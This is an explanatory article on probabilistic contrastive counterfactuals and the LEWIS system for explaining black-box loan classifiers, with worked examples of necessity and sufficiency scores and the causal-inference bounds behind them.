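# Probabilistic contrastive counterfactuals as explanations of black-box classifiers

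## Black-box classifiers and contrastive questions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". It is a black box when the people examining it can see only its inputs and outputs, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complex to understand. A probabilistic contrastive counterfactual helps explain such a program's decision by giving the probability that the decision would have been a specified alternative if some attribute of the case had had a specified different value. The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation and from causal statistics. Its best-known implementation is LEWIS, a system that Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi presented in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021).

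The running example in the LEWIS paper is a loan-approval algorithm, built on a public German credit dataset, that turns down an applicant called Maeve. Maeve could reasonably ask which details on the form counted against the application, what would have got the loan approved, and how sure anyone can be of the answers. For one attribute, LEWIS's output reads roughly like this: had the purpose of the loan been furniture, the algorithm would have approved it with probability 28%.

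An explanation of this kind is post hoc, meaning that it is produced after training and doesn't change the model. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to understand directly. The explanation is also model-agnostic, meaning that it works for any classifier, because it needs only inputs and outputs. LEWIS gives local explanations of single decisions, global explanations of the classifier's behaviour over a whole population, and contextual explanations for a group such as the male applicants.

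Several popular tools explain a classifier without looking inside it, but they return different things. LIME feeds the classifier many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a simple model to its outputs, and returns that model's weights. SHAP takes the difference between the classifier's output for the case and its average output, and divides it among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and returns the resulting loss of accuracy. Minimal-change counterfactual methods return the closest altered version of the case that receives the other decision.

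LIME, SHAP and permutation importance address which details mattered to a decision, and minimal-change counterfactuals address what would have changed it. Galhotra and colleagues object to both. They argue that importance scores track correlations between inputs and outputs when the user wants causes, and that the smallest changes ignore how attributes depend on one another, so a person may be unable to make them. The first objection seems a little hasty, because a tool that feeds altered inputs to a classifier does show how the classifier responds to them, which is causal knowledge about the classifier. The tool doesn't provide causal knowledge about applicants, for example that savings tend to rise when income does.

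### Fact and foil

The idea of contrastive explanation is older than machine learning. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, and nobody wants all of it. The causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. A "rather than" clause is one way of indicating which part is wanted. For example, if someone asks why Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, the answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the others, so it doesn't answer the question.

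Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to this account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton instead requires a cause that made the difference, which in many cases means a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the contrasting case. Low savings would explain why a lender refused Maeve rather than a neighbour only if the neighbour's savings were not also low.

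Lipton conceded that his model works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. The ideal experiment he saw behind it is impossible, since it would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. He also noticed that this comparison awkwardly requires working backwards, from a different outcome to the earlier things that would have been different. Probabilistic contrastive counterfactuals also compare a case with itself, but they work forwards. They hold the applicant fixed, change the attribute, and follow the consequences to the decision. This question is better defined, but only once someone has specified what else changes along with the attribute.

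The vocabulary reached explainable AI mainly through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller took two terms from Lipton, "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the event the questioner expected instead. He distinguished the foil from the counterfactual, by which he meant the hypothetical case where the cause is absent. In Maeve's case, the fact is the refusal, the foil is approval, and the counterfactual is a different loan purpose.

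The choice of foil can decide whether an answer is useful. In an example from *Explainable AI* (2017), a second paper by Miller and colleagues, "Because he was hot" explains why Mr Jones opened the window rather than leaving it shut, but it is useless if the questioner had expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that just as well. People usually leave the foil unspoken for the listener to guess. Experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) support the view that listeners do this by working out which alternative becomes salient once the outcome is known. Language models diverged from people enough that the paper suggests chatbot users may have to state the foil outright.

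In a two-class decision, naming the foil narrows the question very little, because the only alternative to refusal is approval. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P. For a loan classifier, then, most of the narrowing has to come from contrasting attribute values, such as furniture rather than whatever purpose Maeve gave. An applicant may also have a different contrast in mind, such as "why me and not my neighbour?" or "why this year, when the bank approved me last year?". Miller's survey includes both patterns, along with an objection from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that every why-question has a hidden foil because some people are just curious how a fact came about.

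Another of Miller's findings is in tension with using probabilities to explain decisions. He wrote that "probabilities probably don't matter", because people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with an underlying cause. This objection applies only partly to a LEWIS score, which attaches a probability to a causal claim. Whether "28%" adds anything for Maeve beyond "the purpose of the loan counted against you" is an empirical question about people that no definition can settle.

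Miller also formalized contrastive explanation without using probability. His definition builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causes, which classifies each candidate as a cause of an event or not. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, showed that Miller's definition inherits faults from the original Halpern–Pearl definition of explanation. In a standard example, lightning or a dropped match would each be enough to start a forest fire, but the Halpern–Pearl definition gives no explanation of the fire. LEWIS uses the same kind of causal model but estimates how probable a different outcome would have been.

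### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model is a set of equations that define each variable as a function of its causes and unrecorded background factors. For example, a model of a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants could have three variables: income, savings and the lender's decision.

- Income is high for half the applicants, for reasons outside the model.
- Savings depend on income and on habit. Whatever their income, 60% of people have high savings only if their income is high, 20% always have high savings, and 20% never do.
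- The classifier approves an application if income and savings are both high.

The causal diagram leaves out the equations and keeps only the arrows: from income to savings, from income to the decision, and from savings to the decision. The equations produce these applicants:

| Income | Savings | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 400 | Approve |
| High | Low | 100 | Refuse |
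| Low | High | 100 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 400 | Refuse |

Of the 500 applicants with high savings, the lender approves 400, or 80%. That figure exaggerates the effect of savings on approval, because most people with high savings also have high incomes. An intervention isolates the effect of savings by replacing the equation for savings with the value "high" for everyone and leaving the other equations unchanged. The decision an applicant would then receive is a potential outcome, written $O_{S \leftarrow \text{high}}$. Under this intervention, the 500 people with high incomes get loans and the other 500 still do not, so the lender would approve 50% of applicants if everyone had high savings.

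"What if this refused applicant had had high savings?" has a different answer, because the refusal is evidence about the applicant. Of the 600 refused applicants, only the 100 with high incomes and low savings would get approved if they had high savings, or one in six. If we also know that the applicant has low savings, the group shrinks to 500 and the probability rises to 20%, so the population figure of 50% would badly mislead such an applicant. LEWIS reports this last probability, which conditions on both the refusal and the low savings, as a sufficiency score.

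Pearl's general procedure for such questions has three steps. Use what is known about the case to update beliefs about the background factors; make the intervention; then run the equations forward. Summed over the possible background factors $u$, for a case with known facts $k$, the calculation is

$$\Pr(O_{S \leftarrow \text{high}} = 1 \mid k) = \sum_u \Pr(O_{S \leftarrow \text{high}}(u) = 1)\,\Pr(u \mid k).$$

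The hypothetical lender's decisions involve no randomness, so the 20% reflects only ignorance about the applicant. Anyone who learned the applicant's income would replace the 20% with 0% or 100%.

The arrows between attributes matter because changing one attribute can change another. For the 400 refused applicants with low income and low savings, changing only the recorded income to "high" would not change any decision. Raising their actual incomes would also raise the savings of the 300 whose savings depend on income, and the lender would then approve 75% of the group. This difference is income's indirect influence, meaning its effect on the decision through another attribute, in this case savings.

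If all the equations are known, these figures can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Real lenders don't have such equations for their applicants, so Galhotra and colleagues assume that the user knows only the causal diagram. They draw the same distinction with repayment periods. Given their diagram, one can use historical data, adjusted for gender and age, to work out how many applicants would get loans if all of them chose to repay over 24 months. The question of how many denied applicants would have got loans with that period is about people whose outcome is already known, and the diagram and data generally can't settle it without further assumptions.

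### From attributable disease to LEWIS

Epidemiologists and courts asked this second kind of question well before anyone asked it about software. For example, if a patient was exposed to a chemical and fell ill, how probable is it that the patient would have stayed healthy without the exposure? Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe how epidemiologists commonly estimate this probability with the excess risk ratio, which is 1 minus the reciprocal of the relative risk. If 30 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 10 in 1,000 unexposed people do, the relative risk is 3 and the excess risk ratio is two thirds. Courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as their test of responsibility, because it means the ratio is above one half, or "more probable than not".

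James Robins and Sander Greenland were among those who showed that this reading assumes too much. Tian and Pearl cite their 1989 work for the point that even when no third factor distorts the comparison, the probability depends on the functional relationship between exposure and illness, which cannot be determined from frequencies alone. Without such distortion, the excess risk ratio is a lower bound on the probability, and the two are equal if exposure also never protects anybody. The courts' rule is therefore conservative. A claimant with a relative risk of 1.5 fails the test, even though the probability that the exposure caused the illness may well be above one half.

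In 1999 Pearl defined these quantities within structural causal models. The probability of necessity is the probability that an effect would have been absent without its cause, among cases where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the effect would have occurred had the cause been present, among cases where neither occurred. Tian and Pearl note that it is useful to policymakers who worry about exposing a healthy population. The third quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Galhotra and colleagues applied all three to classifiers in a system named after David Lewis, treating an attribute value as the cause and a favourable decision as the effect. They let the user restrict the scores to a context and added a search for changes an applicant could make.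 Refused applicants, such as Maeve, get the sufficiency score. Irrfan, who was approved, gets the necessity score: had his credit history been worse, the algorithm would have refused him with probability 53%.

Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether to trust numbers like 28% and 53%, but each has limits. A proof can show that a formula gives the right score whenever its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for a particular lender. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations, so the true score is known and any error in the estimate can be measured, but only for worlds like the simulated one. On real data, nobody observes what would have happened to Maeve with a different loan purpose. Researchers can still check whether methods disagree, whether a ranking fits what experts expect, and how the classifier responds to an edited form, but they cannot see how the applicant's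 other attributes would have changed. An application shows that a method runs on somebody's actual problem and produces output they can use. Only studies of people can show whether explanations help anyone understand, predict or contest a decision, and even those need care because people can find a false explanation fully satisfying.

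## The necessity and sufficiency scores

LEWIS explains decisions by filling in the blanks in a sentence. *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis* (Wang, Galhotra and colleagues, 2021) gives the template, which can be paraphrased as "Of the people who had [attribute value] and received [decision], [percentage] would have received [the other decision] if the value had been [different value]." In Maeve's case, of the applicants who gave the same loan purpose as she did and were refused, 28% would have been approved if the purpose had been furniture. The percentage is a necessity score when the sentence describes approved applicants and a sufficiency score when it describes refused applicants.

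In the formulas for the scores, $X$ is the attribute, $x$ is its more favourable value and $x'$ is a less favourable one. Approval is $o$, refusal is $o'$, and $k$ is the context, meaning the other attributes that determine which applicants the score covers. The subscript $X \leftarrow x$ marks the decision that would follow if $X$ had the value $x$.

$$\text{Necessity} = \Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x,\, o,\, k)$$

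The necessity score is the probability that an applicant who fits the context $k$, has $X = x$, and was approved would have been refused if $X$ had been $x'$.

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x',\, o',\, k)$$

The sufficiency score is the probability that an applicant would be approved if $X$ were $x$, given that $X$ is actually $x'$, the applicant was refused, and the applicant fits the context $k$.

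$$\text{Necessity and sufficiency} = \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x},\; o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid k)$$

The necessity and sufficiency score, or joint score, is the probability that an applicant who fits $k$ would be approved if $X$ were $x$ and refused if $X$ were $x'$. It covers everyone in the context, whatever decision they actually received.

The conditions to the right of the bar are easy to miss when the formula is put into words. Wang and colleagues describe necessity as the probability, for individuals with attributes $k$, that the decision "would be negative instead of positive had X been x′ instead of x". The two "instead of" phrases express the conditions $x$ and $o$. A reader who misses them will think the score is a share of everyone in the context, when it is a share of the approved people who have the favourable value.

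### A lender that never sees the job

A second hypothetical lender also has 1,000 applicants, and these equations describe them:

- Half of the applicants have a stable job.
- Savings depend on the job and on a hidden number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. People with a stable job have high savings if their number is below 0.8. People without one have high savings if it is below 0.3.
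- Credit history is good with probability 0.6, independently of everything else.
- The classifier approves an application if savings are high and credit history is good. The job is not one of its inputs.

So 30% of people would have high savings with or without a stable job, 50% would have them only with a stable job, and 20% would not have them either way. The lender approves 240 of the 500 applicants with stable jobs and 90 of the 500 without.

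Pearl's three steps give the necessity score of a stable job. The first is abduction. An approved applicant with a stable job must have a good credit history and a hidden number below 0.8, and all values below 0.8 are still equally likely. The second step, action, replaces the equation for the job with "not stable". The third is prediction. The applicant's savings now stay high only if the hidden number is below 0.3, which has probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% of these applicants would lose the loan, so the necessity score is 0.625.

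The sufficiency score is computed over the 410 refused applicants without a stable job. Their refusals could be due to low savings, a bad history or both, so abduction leaves more possibilities open. With a stable job, only those whose hidden number is between 0.3 and 0.8 and whose history is good would get a loan. There are 500 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 150 of them, so the score is 150/410 ≈ 0.366. The joint score is the share of all applicants who would get a loan with a stable job but not without one, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

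| Attribute | Necessity | Sufficiency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 0.625 | 0.366 | 0.30 |
| Good credit history | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| High savings | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Savings and history each have a necessity of 1 because the classifier approves only applicants with both high savings and a good history. Their sufficiency differs because good histories are slightly more common than high savings. A refused applicant with low savings has a 60% chance of having a good history, while a refused applicant with a bad history has a 55% chance of having high savings. The job has a joint score of 0.30, even though the classifier doesn't use it as an input, and it influences the decision only through savings.

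### Why one score isn't enough

In his 1999 paper, Pearl argued that an explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. A test of necessity alone would count oxygen as the explanation of every house fire, since no fire would have broken out without it. Shooting at somebody from 1,000 metres away would fail a test of sufficiency alone, because shots from that distance rarely hit, yet if the shot did hit and kill the person, that fact should weigh heavily in deciding whether the shooter is to blame.

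He also proved that the scores react differently to changes in the surrounding process, so someone who sees only one of them can miss a change. Suppose the lender starts turning down a random 10% of the applications the classifier approves. The necessity of a stable job stays at 0.625, because anyone who still got a loan must have escaped the random refusals. But its sufficiency falls from 0.366 to about 0.32, because a stable job now leads to a loan less reliably. If the lender instead gives loans to a random 10% of all applicants regardless of the classifier, sufficiency stays at 0.366 and necessity falls to about 0.51, because some people with stable jobs would have got a loan anyway.

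The joint score is not independent of the other two. An attribute with two values satisfies

$$\text{Joint} = \Pr(x, o \mid k) \times \text{Necessity} + \Pr(x', o' \mid k) \times \text{Sufficiency}.$$

The proof concerns people who would be approved with a stable job and refused without one. Those who have a stable job were in fact approved, so they count towards necessity, and those who don't were refused, so they count towards sufficiency. The proof assumes only what Tian and Pearl call the consistency condition, that setting an attribute to the value it already has changes nothing. For the job, the sum is 0.24 × 0.625 + 0.41 × 0.366, or 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For history it is 0.33 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.55, and for savings 0.33 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.60.

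If the attribute has a third value, some applicants have neither $x$ nor $x'$, but the decisions about them might still depend on which of the two they were assigned. Such applicants count towards the joint score but not towards the necessity score or the sufficiency score. Galhotra and colleagues therefore state the relation as an inequality, in which the joint score can exceed the weighted sum by at most the share of applicants with other values. It becomes an equality when the attribute is binary.

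*Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024), which applies LEWIS to credit ratings, uses the term "reversal probability" for necessity and sufficiency. It describes the joint score as balancing the two and treats it as a measure of feature importance. "Reversal probability" is a good name, but "balancing" is a bit misleading because the weights in the sum usually add up to less than 1, so the joint score needn't lie between the other two. The joint score for the job is 0.30, lower than both 0.625 and 0.366, because it also counts people whose decision wouldn't change if their job did, such as everyone with a bad credit history.

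### Populations, groups and individuals

The user sets the context $k$ to get global, contextual or local scores. An empty context gives global scores, one that specifies some attributes gives contextual scores, and one that specifies all of them gives local scores. Strictly speaking, local scores describe everyone with the same attribute values.

The global score can differ greatly from the scores for particular groups. The global sufficiency of a stable job is 0.366, but this averages over two groups with very different chances. Of the 410 refused applicants without a stable job, 200 have a bad credit history, and none of them would get a loan if they had a stable job. The other 210 have a good history, and 150 of them, or 71%, would get a loan. Wang and colleagues compared age groups in this way in their demonstration on the German credit data. They found that account status was more necessary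 for younger applicants than for older ones, meaning that a larger share of the approved younger applicants would have been refused if their account status had been poor.

If a classifier involves no randomness and the context contains every other input, an attribute that doesn't affect other attributes has a local score of either 0 or 1. For example, changing credit history gives the classifier a fully specified form, which it either approves or refuses. The user could find the score by editing the form and running the classifier again. With the same context, only attributes like the job, whose effect on savings depends on something hidden, get local scores in between. So for a classifier of this kind, a local score strictly between 0 and 1, such as Maeve's 28%, has three possible explanations: the attribute affects other attributes, the context leaves out some of the inputs, or the estimate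 pools cases that only resemble hers. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although they have quite different meanings for the applicant.

In a local explanation, LEWIS also separates the attribute values that counted for the applicant from those that counted against. A value contributes negatively if a better value would probably have led to approval, and positively if a worse value would probably have led to refusal. An intermediate value can do both. For example, medium savings may count for an applicant compared with no savings and against them compared with high savings. A method that gives each attribute a single signed number would have to combine these opposing contributions into one.

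### Which contrast value?

An attribute with five values has ten pairs of values to compare, each with its own three scores. To give the attribute one number, Galhotra and colleagues take the maximum over the pairs. This measures how much the attribute can matter, but not how much it usually does.

LiNGAM's *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, a tutorial from an open-source project on causal discovery, prints the scores for every pair, which makes it possible to see what the maximum leaves out. The tutorial simulates data with six attributes, sorts each into five levels, trains a classifier called a random forest, and computes the scores from the classifier's predictions. These are some of the results for one attribute, x1:

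| Levels of x1 compared | Necessity | Sufficiency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Lowest and fourth | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest and highest | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Fourth and highest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum joint score is 0.69, but someone at the fourth level gains nothing from moving to the fifth. Necessity is a worse summary. It reaches its maximum of 1 even for the two lowest levels, where the change affects only 6% of decisions, because the classifier gives nobody at the lowest level a favourable prediction. A rare value that always leads to rejection can also make an attribute look indispensable. If ten people in 1,000 have been bankrupt and a lender refuses them all, not having been bankrupt has a necessity of 1 for every approved applicant, including those who were never close to bankruptcy.

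The maximum is also sensitive to noise. In the equations behind the tutorial's data, raising x1 always raises the outcome on balance, so the contrast between the lowest and highest levels should have the largest effect. But the printed maximum is for the lowest and fourth levels. The random forest may have learned a rule that isn't quite monotonic in x1, or there may have been too few cases at the highest level for a good estimate. Either way, picking the largest of ten estimates favours those that happen to be too high, and an attribute with more values has more contrasts in which this can happen.

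Taking the maximum of each score separately can also mislead the user. For another attribute, x4, the highest necessity (0.85) and the highest sufficiency (0.65) belong to different pairs of values, so a chart of the maxima would show a combination of scores that no single pair has. LiNGAM's tutorial avoids this by finding the pair with the largest joint score and reporting all three scores for that pair. Printing the pair next to the scores, along with how many people have each value, would be better still.

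The contrast that maximises sufficiency can be useless to an applicant. A 25-year-old might learn that twenty years with the same employer would almost certainly have secured the loan. This may be true of the classifier, but the applicant can't act on it. LEWIS has a separate procedure for recourse that searches only the attributes a person could change.

Some attributes have no obvious order from worse to better. It isn't clear, for example, whether a loan for furniture is more favourable than a loan for a car. The order matters because the necessity and sufficiency scores measure the effects of changes in opposite directions. LiNGAM's tutorial orders the values by how often the favourable outcome occurs with each. This is practical, but it can go wrong if, say, people who borrow for cars also tend to have higher incomes. LEWIS also needs a finite list of values, so someone has to choose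 where to divide attributes such as income into bands.

A score is also undefined when the group it conditions on is empty. For example, the necessity score for $x$ is undefined if the classifier approves no one with value $x$. LiNGAM's code returns 0 in these cases and also rounds negative estimates up to 0, so a printed 0 doesn't always mean that the attribute had no influence.

### More than two outcomes

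The definitions assume a favourable and an unfavourable decision. LEWIS extends them to ordered outcomes by setting a threshold and treating outcomes at or above it as favourable and those below it as unfavourable.

Suppose the second lender now offers its standard interest rate to applicants with both high savings and a good history, a higher rate to those with only one of these, and no loan to those with neither. If the positive outcome is getting the standard rate, the joint score of a stable job is still 0.30. If the positive outcome is getting any loan, the score is 0.20 (0.4 × 0.5), because the job now makes the difference for people who have a bad history and whose savings depend on the job. Reporting only one score would understate the job's effect, since it improves the outcome by one level for half of all applicants.

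That last figure comes from the equations. The scores of 0.30 and 0.20 aren't enough to determine whether the same people benefit at both cuts, in which case the job would move some of them from refusal straight to the standard rate. A question like this about particular grades needs its own probability. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) points out that the three binary probabilities aren't enough to answer every question about causes and effects with several values, and derives bounds for the wider family of probabilities.

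### When two attributes have to change together

Of the second lender's 670 refused applicants, 180 have both low savings and a bad credit history. For each of them, the local sufficiency of high savings is 0, because the bad history would still lead to a refusal. The local sufficiency of a good history is also 0, because of the low savings. A stable job has a local sufficiency of 0 as well. If an explanation considered only one attribute at a time, more than a quarter of refused applicants would be told that nothing on the form made any difference.

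The same thing can happen with approvals. If a lender requires either high savings or a guarantor, an applicant with both would still get the loan if only one of them were missing, so each has a necessity score of 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim of two simultaneous fatal shots.

The definitions allow $X$ to stand for several attributes at once. Changing savings and history together has a sufficiency of 1 for all 180 applicants, and LiNGAM's code accepts sets of attributes. It is hard to know which sets to try. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, each with its own combinations of values, and many of these combinations will be rare or absent in the data.

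Even a set of attributes with a sufficiency of 1 can leave open which of them explains the decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) gives the example of an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her credit would not help, because the bank would never check it, and changing only her gender would lead the bank to check her credit and reject her for that. Changing both would get her the loan, so the pair has a sufficiency of 1. But this score does not distinguish between gender and credit, even though it seems clear that the bank rejected Alice for being a woman.

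In a noisier version of the example, single-attribute scores rank the wrong attribute higher. The bank now checks the credit of 20% of women and approves 90% of those who pass. It checks the credit of 90% of men and approves 5% of those who fail. Given Alice's gender, credit and rejection, good credit would have got her a loan with probability 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, while being a man would have done so with probability 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Credit therefore scores four times as high as gender, although there is an 80% chance that the bank never looked at Alice's credit.

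Urbaniak and colleagues blame this on the scores, which can't hold fixed what actually happened at intermediate steps. That seems right about the size of the gender score, but the ranking depends partly on what the user knows. If the bank's records show that nobody checked Alice's credit, the user can add this to the context, and the score for credit drops to 0 while the score for gender stays at around 4%. Someone who sees only the application form and the decision can't do this, because the step where credit would be checked is inside the black box.

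## What data can tell about the scores

Without a lender's equations, the scores have to be estimated from records. Each score depends on both the decision a person received and the one the same person would have received with a different value of the attribute, but the records contain only the first.

If an attribute affects no others, we can find out what the classifier would have decided by changing that attribute on the form and running the classifier again. This doesn't work for the stable job, because the job also affects the applicant's savings, and nobody can observe what those would have been without it.

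### The range that an experiment leaves

For the second lender's 600 applicants with a good credit history, the decision depends on savings alone. Of these applicants, 240 of the 300 with a stable job got a loan (80%), compared with 90 of the 300 without one (30%). Chance alone determines who has a stable job in this example, as in a perfect experiment, so the two groups don't differ systematically in any other way.

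The necessity score is the share of the 240 successful applicants with stable jobs who would have been rejected without those jobs. Since the groups are alike, 70% of the people with stable jobs, or 210 of the 300, would have been rejected without them. But the experiment doesn't show which 210. Sixty of the 300 were rejected even with a stable job. If all 60 are among the 210, the other 150 must be successful applicants, and the necessity score is 150/240, or 0.625. If none of the 60 are, all 210 are successful applicants, and the score is 210/240, or 0.875.

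At the upper end of this range, 60 people would get a loan only if they did not have a stable job. This could happen if some people save only when their job feels insecure. The lender's equations rule out such people, but the approval rates would be the same if they existed. A larger experiment would therefore not narrow the range.

Tian and Pearl derived the general version. Write $p$ for the approval rate with the favourable value $x$ and $q$ for the rate with $x'$. If no third factor distorts the comparison, then

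$$\max(0,\; p - q) \;\le\; \text{Joint score} \;\le\; \min(p,\; 1 - q).$$

Dividing both limits by $p$ gives the range for necessity, and dividing them by $1 - q$ gives the range for sufficiency. For these applicants, the joint score lies between 0.50 and 0.70, and sufficiency lies between 0.71 and 1. The width of the joint score's range is the smallest of $p$, $q$, $1-p$ and $1-q$. An experiment therefore determines the joint score exactly only if everyone in one of the groups gets the same decision, for example if nobody without a stable job gets a loan. The experiment is least informative when both approval rates are near one half.

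Tian and Pearl divided the population into eight groups according to the actual value of the attribute, the outcome with it and the outcome without it. The sizes of these groups are unknown, but they must add up to the frequencies in the data. Tian and Pearl then used linear programming to find the smallest and largest scores that any allowed set of sizes could produce. These bounds are sharp, which means that narrowing them requires more data or more assumptions.

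### Adding records of what people chose

Outside experiments, people don't get stable jobs by chance. Those who find one may differ from everyone else, so an experiment alone sets no limits on the necessity score for people who found their own jobs. Records alone set none either. Tian and Pearl showed that the two together often do:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\Pr(o) - \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x'})}{\Pr(x, o)}\right) \le \text{Necessity} \le \min\left(1,\; \frac{\Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x'}) - \Pr(x', o')}{\Pr(x, o)}\right)$$

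$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x}) - \Pr(o)}{\Pr(x', o')}\right) \le \text{Sufficiency} \le \min\left(1,\; \frac{\Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x}) - \Pr(x, o)}{\Pr(x', o')}\right)$$

The necessity bounds follow from the same counting as before. The experiment gives the share of all people who would miss out on a loan without a stable job, $\Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x'})$. Subtracting those who actually had no stable job and missed out leaves the people who have stable jobs but would miss out without them. If all of these people got loans, their share gives the upper limit. If they include everyone who missed out despite having a stable job, subtracting those people as well gives the lower limit.

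Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment alone suggests the drug does little harm, with an excess risk ratio of only 0.125, but the combined data give a necessity of exactly 1. If nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die. Non-users make up half of the patients, so their death rate of 28 per 1,000 accounts for all of those deaths. None of the users would have died without the drug, so it must have killed Mr A.

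A small change in the data would remove this certainty. If the experiment had found 14.5 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, the lower limit would drop from 1 to 0.5. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers and that the result ignores sampling error.

The same method can reveal harm that an average hides. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives a second invented case, in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people in an experiment escape a virus. The experiment alone implies that between 5% and 52% of people would escape the virus only if vaccinated. Li and Pearl then add records of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated, in which 210 of 660 vaccinated people and 90 of 840 unvaccinated people escaped the virus. The range narrows to between 33% and 41%, and they conclude that the vaccine is effective.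 But the share it protects minus the share it harms must equal the experiment's 5-point difference, so their numbers also imply that between 28% and 36% of people would catch the virus only if vaccinated.

### Monotonicity and adjustment

Lenders have records, but they don't run experiments that assign people stable jobs. LEWIS uses a causal diagram instead of an experiment, and narrows the range to a single number by assuming monotonicity, which means that moving an attribute to a more favourable value never turns an approval into a refusal. In the loan example, this assumption rules out the 60 people who save only when their job is insecure, so the necessity score is exactly 0.625.

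The diagram is needed because of confounding, which occurs when something affects both the attribute and the decision. Suppose older applicants are more likely to have stable jobs and more likely to have savings. A simple comparison of people with and without stable jobs would then attribute some of the effect of age to the job. Backdoor adjustment compares people of the same age and averages the results across ages. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, the variables held fixed must together block every path in the diagram that connects the attribute to the decision and begins with an arrow into the attribute, such as job ← age → savings → decision. They must not include anything the attribute affects.

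If the context $k$ and some further attributes $C$ together meet this criterion, and monotonicity holds, Galhotra and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\sum_c \Pr(o' \mid c, x', k)\Pr(c \mid x, k) - \Pr(o' \mid x, k)}{\Pr(o \mid x, k)}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_c \Pr(o \mid c, x, k)\Pr(c \mid x', k) - \Pr(o \mid x', k)}{\Pr(o' \mid x', k)}$$

$$\text{Joint score} = \sum_c \big(\Pr(o \mid c, x, k) - \Pr(o \mid c, x', k)\big)\Pr(c \mid k).$$

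In the necessity formula, the sum estimates how many of the people with value $x$ would miss out if they had $x'$. Subtracting those who already missed out with $x$ leaves the people who would miss out only because of the change. The subtraction relies on monotonicity, which guarantees that everyone who missed out with $x$ would also miss out with $x'$.

For example, suppose that another 1,000 applicants with good credit histories have these results:

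| Age | Loans among those with a stable job | Loans among those without |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 360 of 400 | 50 of 100 |
| Younger | 60 of 100 | 80 of 400 |

Without their stable jobs, 200 of the 400 older people and 80 of the 100 younger people would miss out, 280 in total. Of these, 80 missed out even with stable jobs, so the job was necessary for the other 200. They make up 200 of the 420 successful applicants with stable jobs, which gives a score of 0.48. Ignoring age would give 0.69 instead, because 74% of all applicants without stable jobs missed out, and the calculation would apply that rate to all 500 people with stable jobs.

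LEWIS makes this simplification if the user has no causal diagram. It assumes that nothing confounds the comparison within the context and that monotonicity holds. Necessity is then $(p - q)/p$ and sufficiency is $(p - q)/(1 - q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the approval rates within the context. These formulas give the right answer for the second lender, where chance determines who has a stable job, but they give 0.69 instead of 0.48 when age matters.

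Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback measures a correlation, which has a causal meaning only if both assumptions are true. They argue that existing methods such as LIME and SHAP also rest on causal assumptions, which are often unstated. That is a reasonable defence of LEWIS against its competitors, but it doesn't make 0.69 more accurate. A display of the scores should at least show whether they come from a diagram or from the fallback.

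### When monotonicity fails

Whether monotonicity holds depends on more than the algorithm, although Galhotra and colleagues describe it as a property of the algorithm. Their formal definition compares the decisions an applicant would receive after a change in an attribute, and those decisions also depend on how the applicant's other attributes would respond. A classifier that always favours higher savings can still violate monotonicity with respect to jobs if some people save more when their job is insecure, and testing the classifier can't rule this out.

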